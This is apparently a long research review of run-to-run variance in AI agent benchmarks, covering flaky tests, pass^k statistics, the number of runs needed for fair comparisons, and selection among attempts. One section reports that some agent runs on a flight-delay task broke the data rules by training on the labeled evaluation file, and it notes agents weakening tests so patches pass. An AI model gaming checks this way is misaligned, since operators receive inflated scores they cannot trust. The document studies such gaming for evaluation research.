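| pass^5 | 48.4% | 11.6% |
| Share of the largest possible drop from pass@1 to pass^5 | 29% | 68% |

The last row accounts for the average score, so the lower score in R2E-Gym doesn't explain the loss of consistency. In that harness, many tasks that the model could have solved dependably became ones it solved only sometimes.

One possible reason is that R2E-Gym allowed at most 100 tool calls per run, while nano-agent allowed 500. If Devstral-2 often needs around 100 calls, the cap would act like a time limit set close to the usual length of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report how many runs reached the cap. The model may instead have handled R2E-Gym's tools less well. Rerunning Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym with a cap of 500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

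### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on a network connection or on timing. If flaky tests make the grader randomly reject a fraction $f$ of correct solutions on every task, even a perfect agent's pass^k falls to $(1-f)^k$. When $f$ is 2 percent, its pass^8 is 85 percent. The loss is smaller if the same 2 percent average comes from a few tasks. For example, if 4 percent of tasks have tests that fail half the time and the rest have reliable tests, pass^8 is 96 percent.

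In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured flakiness on SWE-bench Verified by regrading existing patches. The patches came from 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own program and tests the new versions. The researchers graded each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core, always in a new container.

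Under normal conditions, the verdict varied for only two of the 1,929 evaluations, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. The shortage of processing power changed the majority verdict for only those two. These results imply that two gradings of the same patch disagree less than 0.1 percent of the time, whereas two runs of a typical agent disagree about 20 percent of the time. Flaky tests therefore explain almost none of the inconsistency on these tasks. However, the patches came from only three code repositories, and the containers had no network access, which removes a common cause of flakiness.

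Constant differences between set-ups were more common. For 23 evaluations, all six new verdicts contradicted the archived one. Nine of these involved tests that needed to fetch a web page, and seven followed a revision to the list of required tests. The other seven were on one Django task, and the contradictions disappeared when Ding and colleagues repeated the work on another machine. Rebuilding the container images changed the majority verdict for 16 evaluations.

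Other benchmarks may be flakier. In a separate study of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Ding and colleagues found a task whose reference solution crashed in one of three runs. Some evaluators exclude unreliable tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organization leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its infrastructure.

### Faulty tasks

An agent usually fails consistently on a task with a wrong answer key. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) identifies three SWE-bench tasks that all eight agents in its study failed because of bugs in the benchmark's software. On `astropy-7606`, every agent passed all the tests but the software still recorded a failure. Weak tests can instead let an agent pass consistently with a wrong solution. *UTBoost* (2025) identifies 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests.

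Faults were especially common in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues report that *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned task set lists the kinds of error: answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, and requests that were impossible because they referred to past dates.

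When Rabanser and colleagues removed these faulty tasks, accuracy rose substantially but consistency did not reliably improve. That would make sense if agents had been failing many of the tasks every time, since consistent failure counts as perfect consistency. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the original and cleaned task sets imply that about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks succeeded.

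A constant fault in the grader can also make an agent look inconsistent. Ding and colleagues tested an offline grader that stored only the software packages used by the reference solution. On one task from Flipt, an open-source project, it rejected patches from three models because each patch added a library version that the grader hadn't stored. All the patches passed once the researchers supplied the missing versions. An agent that chose different versions in different runs could therefore pass some runs and fail others, even if every patch was correct and the grader always gave the same patch the same verdict.

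### An experiment to separate the causes

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists possible sources of variation in the agent, the environment and the evaluation software, including unstable responses, rate limits, retries and timeouts, but marks their effects as unquantified. An experiment could measure these effects by fixing almost everything at first, then letting one more source vary at each stage. Researchers would need to host an open-weight model on their own servers and run the same tasks repeatedly at every stage.

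| Stage | What can vary | Disagreement rate measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade a fixed patch | The tests and the grading machine | Under 0.1% |
| Replay a fixed trajectory | Also the environment's responses | No known measurement |
| Run the agent at temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels | Also the model's reactions to those responses | No known measurement |
| Run it at temperature 0 on an ordinary server | Also rounding errors | About 22% |
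| Run it at the recommended temperature | Also random sampling | About 15% |

The first figure comes from Ding and colleagues. The last two are averages implied by the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report for their six model-harness pairs. The difference between 22 and 15 percent could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that sampling makes agents more consistent.

Replaying a trajectory, by running its recorded commands in new containers and comparing the outputs and final grades, would show how much the environment varies. To learn whether that variation changes the agent's behavior, researchers would also need to have the model respond to the new outputs. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, the model always writes the same text for the same context, so any difference between two runs must start outside the model. Such differences may be common.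 For instance, the Python testing tool pytest prints how long the tests took, which can put different text into the context even when every test gives the same result.

Existing work covers parts of these two missing stages. Thinking Machines showed that batch-invariant kernels make a single answer repeatable, but its test didn't involve tools. Mahale described how to replay a run with its later actions held fixed and published a plan for an experiment on a live system, but had no suitable system to carry it out on.

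The results may differ when a language model does the grading. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, regraded fixed trajectories three times and repeated the full runs three times. Regrading alone gave standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 for full reruns. A full rerun includes a new grading, so its scores should vary at least as much as those from regrading alone. Kimi's scores varied less in the full reruns, which suggests that three repetitions are too few to separate the agent's variance from the grader's.

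Even with enough runs, researchers couldn't measure each cause's share by subtracting each stage from the next, because the result could depend on the order of the stages. Suppose any changed token makes the rest of a run unpredictable. Rounding errors alone would then cause as much disagreement as sampling alone, or as both together. Whichever cause the researchers introduced second would appear to add nothing, and in the table's order that is sampling.

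The experiment therefore also needs a condition with random sampling and batch-invariant kernels. If disagreement is about as high with sampling alone as with rounding alone, an operator who removes only one should expect little improvement in consistency.

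## How many runs a fair comparison needs

When two agents' benchmark scores differ by two points, one agent may be better, or the gap may be run-to-run variation. The number of runs needed to tell depends on how often each agent's results on individual tasks change between runs.

### From task results to score noise

The link between the disagreement rate $D$ and the run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$ comes from adding up the variance of each task's result, $p(1-p)$. If the results on different tasks are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum of $T$ results by $T$ divides its variance by $T^2$:

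$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t) = \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{T} = \frac{D}{2T}.$$

The formula can also be used to calculate how often two runs disagree from the run-to-run standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks gives $D = 2 \times 500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.225$, so two runs disagree on about 22 percent of the tasks, or roughly 112, even though their scores typically differ by only about 2 points.

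The 1.5-point figure is the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. Each of their estimates rests on only ten whole-benchmark scores, so the 95 percent confidence interval around a single estimate of 1.5 is 1.0 to 2.7 points. That range is consistent with any disagreement rate from 11 percent to the maximum of 50 percent.

Task-level results give a much better estimate of run-to-run variance than total scores do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 tasks that a model solves half the time. Estimating the variance task by task was about 500 times more precise than using the five total scores. The typical error falls from about 70 percent to about 3 percent. On a 500-task benchmark, two complete runs are enough to estimate $\sigma$ with a standard error of about 4 percent.

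The task-level method assumes that tasks are independent. If a slow server causes failures on many tasks in the same run, the scores of whole runs will vary more than the formula predicts. An evaluator can calculate $\sigma$ both ways, and a large mismatch may indicate a shared cause of this kind.

### How many runs detect a given difference

Suppose two agents each run the whole benchmark $n$ times. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the usual 5 percent level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 percent of experiments to pass that test, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Solving for $n$ gives

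$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference, $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\delta = 2$, this is $2 \times (2.80 \times 0.75)^2 = 8.8$, so each agent needs nine runs. A difference of 1 point takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues apply the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

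| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Complete benchmark runs per agent, at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power.*

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A stricter test also needs more runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 14 runs of each agent at the 1 percent level, or 15 at the 5 percent level if 95 percent of experiments must detect it. When $\sigma$ is 1.5, an experiment with one run of each agent can reliably detect only differences of at least 5.9 points, and three runs of each lower that minimum to 3.4 points.

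Jarmak points out that too few runs also make the differences that reach significance look too large. If one agent is truly 1 point better and each has three runs, the standard error is 1.2 points, so only an observed lead above 2.4 points is significant. Any significant lead for the better agent will be more than twice its true size. Jarmak recommends choosing the smallest difference that would change a decision before the experiment, and basing the number of runs on it.

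Leaderboards add another problem because readers use them to make many comparisons at once. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and at the 5 percent level about two would appear to differ even if all ten agents were equally good. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that corrects for this. When its developers reanalyzed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant.

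### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

The power formula treats the tasks as fixed, so it covers only how the agents compare on those particular 500 issues. Most teams want to know which agent would be better at similar work, and a different set of 500 issues would give different scores even if every run were deterministic.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. The variance of an agent's average score over $n$ runs then has two parts:

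$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{n}\right].$$

The first part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and the second from differences between runs. More runs reduce only the second part, but more tasks reduce both. For an agent that scores 60 percent on 500 tasks with a disagreement rate of 20 percent, the standard error is 2.2 points after one run and would fall only to 1.7 points with unlimited runs.

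An evaluator with a fixed budget learns more about an agent's average score from new tasks than from repeats of old ones. Repeats become useful when the benchmark has no more tasks, and they are essential for measuring consistency.

Counting repeated runs of a task as separate tasks makes a score look more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average score was 48 percent, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks reduced the standard error to 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

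Tasks can also be related to one another. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from only 12 projects, so an agent that handles one project badly may fail many of its tasks. Miller's factor of three may not apply to code, but the ordinary standard error, which treats tasks as independent, is probably too small.

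### Comparing agents task by task

Pairing removes much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Miller recommends subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and analyzing those differences, rather than comparing two separate averages. A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so most of its effect cancels out. The variance of the average difference is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(p_A-p_B) + \frac{\text{average of } p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } p_B(1-p_B)}{n}\right].$$

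Pairing shrinks only the first term. The randomness in agent A's runs is independent of the randomness in agent B's, so it doesn't cancel, and only more runs or more tasks will reduce it.

The next table applies this to two agents that each score about 60 percent on 500 tasks with a disagreement rate of 20 percent. It assumes their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.9. Each cell gives the smallest difference that 80 percent of experiments would detect.

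| | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 8.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Paired by task | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |

Pairing results by problem and averaging over many answers each help much less alone than together. Wang found the same pattern on the 164 problems in HumanEval. If two typical models each solve about half the problems, with one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

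More runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In the example of two coding agents, even unlimited runs could detect only differences of 2.1 points or more, because the agents have different strengths and another set of tasks might favor the other agent. The nine runs in the power table are enough to detect a 2-point lead on the same 500 tasks, but no number of runs on those tasks would reliably show a 2-point lead on bug fixing in general. In Miller's similar example with 198 questions, generating ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

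Repeats help most when the two agents are closely related. Wang compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. Run-to-run variation contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks. The paired difference between the versions was 1.7 standard errors with one run per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive stages of training.

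Jarmak's retest of her two configurations shows how to handle repeats in a paired analysis. She averaged the three repeats into one score per configuration for each task, which left five pairs to compare. The remaining lead of 0.0035 had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, so the true lead could be zero.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller considers a true-or-false test where a model's success rates on each question at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. At temperature 0, every rate becomes either 0 or 100 percent. This eliminates the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, which more repeats cannot reduce.

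### How uncertain pass^k is

An estimate of pass^k can be very unstable when k is close to the number of runs per task. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents in simulated conversations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The unbiased estimate of its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent, and *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will be well served. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is $0.8^8$, or 16.8 percent. With ten runs, the estimate can take only four values:

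| Successes in 10 runs | Probability, if the true rate is 80% | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

These values average 16.8 percent, as an unbiased estimate should, but a single experiment gives an imprecise estimate. After 8 successes in 10 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is 44 to 97 percent for the success rate and 0.2 to 82 percent for pass^8.

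Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate for a task with $n$ runs:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}\right), \qquad w_r = \binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Here $w_r$ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of $k$ runs share exactly $r$ runs. The more the groups overlap, the less new information each one adds. When $n$ equals $k$ there is only one group, and the variance becomes $p^k(1-p^k)$, the same as for a single yes-or-no result. For a task with a 90 percent success rate, the estimate of pass^5 has a standard error of 49 points with 5 runs, 33 with 10 and 23 with 20.

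Evaluators don't know $p$, so they put the observed success rate into the formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this gives a standard error of zero whenever all the runs succeed or all fail. An agent that succeeds in 10 of 10 runs could still have a true success rate of 74 percent, since an agent with that rate would succeed 10 times in a row 5 percent of the time. Its pass^8 would be 9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that pass^8 on one task is at least 90 percent, an evaluator would need 228 successes in a row.

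Averaging over a benchmark makes these errors manageable. On 100 tasks like the one above, the standard error of pass^5 is 4.9 points with 5 runs per task. Doubling the runs lowers it to 3.3 points, while doubling the tasks lowers it to 3.5 and also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. So if only the average matters and more tasks are available, setting $n$ equal to $k$ is reasonable. An evaluator who also wants to know which tasks are unreliable needs many more than $k$ runs per task.

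Published benchmarks differ in how many times they run each task. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which covers healthcare administration, sets both $n$ and $k$ to 3 to limit the cost, and still needs 6,750 runs for 75 tasks and 30 combinations of model and harness. The run-to-run standard error of each pass^3 can be as high as 5.8 points. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times. It gives formulas for both the unbiased estimate and the shortcut that raises the observed success rate to the power $k$. For a task with 18 successes in 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 55 percent and the shortcut gives 59 percent, so a published figure should state which formula it uses.

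To calculate a 95 percent interval for pass^k, the evaluator estimates pass^k for each task and averages the estimates. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. This interval accounts for variation between runs and in the choice of tasks. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass^3 of 13 percent on 107 operations research tasks has an interval of about 7 to 19 percent. Readers also need $T$, $n$ and $k$ to interpret the interval.

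### Fifty-two runs of one task

A team choosing an agent for a particular job may care about one task rather than a benchmark. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case with 584 runs of their flight-delay task. They first tried six agents with six hosted models, three times each. They then ran three of the agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) 52 times each with two models, and 52 times each with a third, larger model.

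The score is the AUC, the chance that the agent's finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. These are the results for the first two models:

| Agent and model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
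| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The median standard deviation between identical runs of a pairing was 0.0107, about three times the standard deviation of the six means, 0.0036. It was larger even than the range of the six means, 0.0095.

The figures exclude the ten runs, out of 312, in which the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labeled evaluation file. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Counting them would raise the median standard deviation to 0.0133 but hardly change the range of the means.

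With so much variation, the worse agent often wins a small comparison. For pairs of agents on the same model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from one agent with every possible set of three from the other. The agent with the lower overall mean came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, depending on the pair of agents, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

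The researchers estimate the runs needed with the same power formula, rounding $2 \times 2.80^2$ up to 16. The widest gap between two agents was 0.0067 on the larger model, GLM-5.3, which would take about 39 runs of each agent to detect. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash it was 0.0053, which would take 66, and on GLM-5.3 Flash it was 0.0039, which would take 113. With 52 runs per pairing, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.006, so it had enough runs only for the gap on GLM-5.3. The researchers chose the widest gaps after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate them, so detecting the true gaps may take more runs than estimated.

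Some differences were much easier to detect. The average program improved on the starting code by about 0.028, more than twice the variation between runs. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised the mean by 0.0091, and about 21 runs of each model would be enough to detect that gain. With only one run of each, the smaller Flash model would still score higher 28 percent of the time.

A single task can't show which agent is better in general. The order of the agents changed between models, with pi last on GLM-5.3 Flash and first on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Another task could change it again. The three agents were also the top scorers with one of the hosted services in the first round, and agents with similar scores are hard to rank on any task. A large difference is easier to detect. The 47-point gap between Devstral-2 and Qwen3-32B in nano-agent on SWE-bench Verified would be obvious from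 one run of each.

The specific sizes probably won't carry over either. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the standard deviation within a pairing fell to 0.0060 and the range of the means to 0.0021. Identical runs still varied more than the pairings did, so the main finding held. That finding is also good evidence that a three-run trial on one task, which many teams would run, can fail to separate similar agents.

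A trial with enough runs can be affordable when the model is cheap. At list prices without cache discounts, pi cost \$0.45 a run on GLM-5.3 Flash and OpenCode cost \$0.58, so 113 runs of each would cost about \$116. On GLM-5.3, 39 runs each of pi and Hermes would cost about \$750. These estimates leave out reasoning tokens, which made up about a third of all generated tokens in the runs on the two smaller models.

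### Cheaper comparisons

Repeating a whole benchmark costs far more. Detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified with nine runs of each agent takes 9,000 attempts. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) analyzes published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer coding tasks, where attempts by two agents cost an average of \$3.41 each. At that price, 9,000 attempts would cost about \$31,000.

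DeltaSelect cuts the cost by choosing a few tasks that are informative when run only once. DeepSWE's public data include four runs of each task for 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort. For each task, Conn draws one run per combination at random and correlates the results with the combinations' full benchmark scores. He repeats this 10,000 times and ranks the tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlations, so a task ranks highly only if nearly every draw correlates well with the full scores. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a fifth-percentile correlation of at least 0.5. The method then selects tasks in ranked order, skipping any that would exceed a set budget.

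Partial credit accounts for some of the gain. Conn scores a run by the fraction of the new tests it passes, so a nearly complete solution scores higher than a hopeless one. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks would have reached 0.5.

As a demonstration, Conn compared Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. He projects that running each model once on nine tasks would show a significant difference for \$113, compared with \$3,064 for the full set of runs. This comparison overstates the saving. The projected p-value is 0.047, just under the 0.05 threshold, so about half of such experiments would miss the difference. The full set of runs is also far more than is needed to detect a 20-point gap. Running each model once on 109 of the tasks would cost \$741, about six and a half times as much as the nine-task version.

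Conn also used eight selected tasks to improve a set of instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna in the Codex harness. All 13 evaluations cost \$27.86 in total. Eight single runs were enough to show that the final version cost less to run than the first. It was 58 percent cheaper overall and cheaper on all eight tasks, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). The runs were too few to confirm an improvement in quality. The score rose from 36.5 to 42.4 percent, but that could easily be noise (p = 0.33), since repeating an unchanged version moved the score by up to 4.3 points.

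Results on the selected tasks may also differ in another harness. Based on DeepSWE's data, which come from mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort was expected to score about zero on the eight tasks, but it scored 20.4 percent in Codex. Conn therefore advises running the current version of an agent in its own harness before testing any change. He hasn't compared his selection with a random set of tasks at the same cost, so it isn't yet clear how much the ranking contributes.

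## Using several attempts, and making agents more consistent

An operator whose agent gives varying results can run it several times and keep a good result. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, separate two conditions for this to work. At least one attempt has to be correct, which they call coverage, and something has to pick it out from the others. Pass@k measures only coverage, so it is the score an operator would get with a perfect selector. They rate a real selector by how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k it recovers:

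$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after selection}-\text{pass@}1}{\text{pass@}k-\text{pass@}1}.$$

Choosing an attempt at random recovers nothing on average. A selector that prefers bad attempts has a negative recovery.

Good selection among several attempts also makes an agent more consistent if the operator counts the attempts and the selection together as one run. Suppose an agent solves a task in 70 percent of single attempts and reliable tests can identify a correct result. With three attempts per run, the agent succeeds in 97 percent of runs, and pass^8 for the task rises from 6 to 80 percent.

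### Tests, judges and votes

A natural way to choose among several patches is to test them. A project's existing tests often don't cover a newly reported bug, so the agent may have to write its own, and if it misreads the issue, the mistake can affect both the patch and the test. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection with Qwen3-Coder, a small open-weight coding model, on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues. Eight attempts included a correct patch for 46.7 percent of the issues. Choosing among them with the agent's own tests solved 33.5 percent, barely more than the 31.9 percent that the first attempts solved.

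Running each new test on both the original and the patched code makes the test more informative. A test that passes on both can't have detected the bug, so it doesn't count in the patch's favor. Mohsin and colleagues built a search procedure on this idea. It solved 52.8 percent of all 500 issues in about half as many steps as eight ordinary attempts, which solved 46.8 percent.

A language model can also judge which attempt is best. Judges that give whole-number scores often produce ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid most ties by averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. In one of their examples, two attempts sped up a slow database query, but only one checked on the real database that the query still returned the same results. A judge with a five-point scale preferred that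 attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88, so breaking ties at random would make it right about 56 times. With averaging and a 20-level scale, the judge was right 77 times.

Asking a judge repeatedly helps less than it would if its votes were independent, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If a judge prefers the correct attempt 59 percent of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of 101 votes is right about 97 percent of the time. But when Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations instead of using one, accuracy on pairs of attempts rose only from 74.7 to 77.5 percent.

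Voting picks the most common answer, so it needs no judge. It suits questions with short answers, but two correct patches rarely match character for character. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes how some agents work around this. TRAE groups patches whose code has the same structure and favors the largest group, and CodeShellAgent picks the patch nearest the center of the largest cluster. Voting makes the agent's most frequent result even more frequent. If every attempt produces either the correct patch or the same wrong one, a vote among five attempts raises a 70 percent success rate to 84 percent and lowers a 30 percent rate to 16 percent.

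*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared several selectors on the same 16 patches per task. In the paper's own method, an agent explores the repository and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct fix should do. Another model then grades each patch against the checklist without running any code. The table lists the paper's results alongside those of the other studies.

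| Study | Agent and attempts | Selector | pass@1 | After selection | pass@k | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 8 | The agent's own tests | 31.9% | 33.5% | 46.7% | 11% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 16 | Voting by similarity | 39.6% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 31% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 16 | Tests by a stronger model | 39.6% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 36% |
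| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 16 | Judge | 39.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% | 41% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 16 | Checklist | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Kwok and colleagues | GPT-5.5, 5 | Judge | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano, 8 | Judge | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

*The GPT-5.5 results are for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the gain is about three of 89 tasks. The others are for SWE-bench Verified.*

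The four rows from one study are the best guide to which selector works better, since the other rows differ in agent, tasks and number of attempts. But those four rows don't show that selection is the best use of the money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests and checklists, and GPT-5 did the judging. Both are much stronger than Qwen3-Coder, so an operator might do better to give one of them the task directly.

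The 78 percent recovery in the last row isn't typical either, because recovery depends on the agent. With patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, selection recovered 24 percent of the gap. Giving the judge access to the repository raised this to 40 percent, even though the judge's accuracy on a pair of patches rose only from 54 to 59 percent. The use of a separate run for the 67.0 percent baseline matters less, since ordinary run-to-run variation of 1.4 points in that figure would move the 78 percent recovery only between about 75 and 81 percent.

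Extra attempts soon add little. For GPT-5.4 nano, going from eight attempts to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0 to 79.2 percent. Of the tasks that the whole system failed, 89 percent had no correct patch among the eight attempts, so a better judge couldn't have helped. More varied attempts might help. Mohsin and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-Coder tried an average of only 1.41 different places in the code per issue over eight attempts. When they gave the agent eight different sets of instructions on how to approach a problem, at least one attempt succeeded on 61.0 percent of the 500 issues.

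### Why the best score may come from a broken rule

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their flight-delay task 52 times for each of six pairings. Selecting among runs is easy in this task because every program has a numerical score. They calculated what an operator would get by drawing several runs at random, discarding any that broke the task's data rules, and keeping the program with the best score on an evaluation file. The table gives that program's AUC on hidden flights.

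| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raised the median by 0.0081, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098. The 5th percentile rose by 0.0135 and the 95th by only 0.0054, so the main benefit was protection against an unusually bad result. Using the hidden flights themselves to choose among the attempts would have given almost the same results. Three attempts cost roughly \$2 and ten cost \$8, not including the work of checking them for violations.

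A few runs can be enough to get a better program, even though they are far too few to rank the agents. The operator only has to compare finished programs, and can measure each one precisely with a large evaluation file.

Selecting runs by score alone would have favored cheating. The seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from programs that broke the data rules, and excluding the rule-breakers lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A random draw of ten runs would include at least one of those seven 20 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring run in the draw would then be one that broke the rules.

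A hidden test set doesn't solve this problem. Some of the programs used the labeled evaluation file for training. That file came from the same year as the hidden flights, so the forbidden data may really have improved their predictions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise rejecting programs that break the rules before ranking the rest and, where possible, making violations impossible. For example, an operator can use a scoring service that gives the agent a score without showing it the evaluation labels. In bug fixing, a similar shortcut is to weaken a test until the patch passes, and Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists include items against this.

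Part of the gain from selection was also specific to the year. On flights from the following year, the best of three beat a single attempt by only 0.0022. The researchers devised the selection rule after they had scored the runs, so a test on a new task would be stronger evidence.

### What training does to consistency

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@k and pass^k by very different amounts. If training raises the success rate on a task from 50 to 90 percent, pass^8 rises from 0.4 to 43 percent, while pass@8 barely changes because it was already above 99 percent. If training instead raises the success rate from zero to 5 percent, pass@8 rises from zero to 34 percent and pass^8 stays near zero.

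Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report that Yue and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in mathematical reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach but doesn't extend that reach. Such training would still help anyone who wants consistency.

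Zhai and colleagues argue that agents with tools are different. They trained a small model to search for facts, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches in sequence. The trained model solved 81 questions at least once, and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven fairly often (p = 0.22). A model can also fail all 64 attempts at a question it is able to solve. If its success rate were 1 percent, this would happen about half the time.

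Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, report a similar advantage on four kinds of task, including programming, and trace it to better recovery from mistakes. On the programming task, the trained model wrote the better next step in only 46.8 percent of situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake and let each model continue, however, the trained model succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for the original. Better recovery should make outcomes more consistent, because a bad early step is less likely to ruin the run. But recovery takes extra turns, and the advantage shrank or reversed when the researchers allowed only a few.

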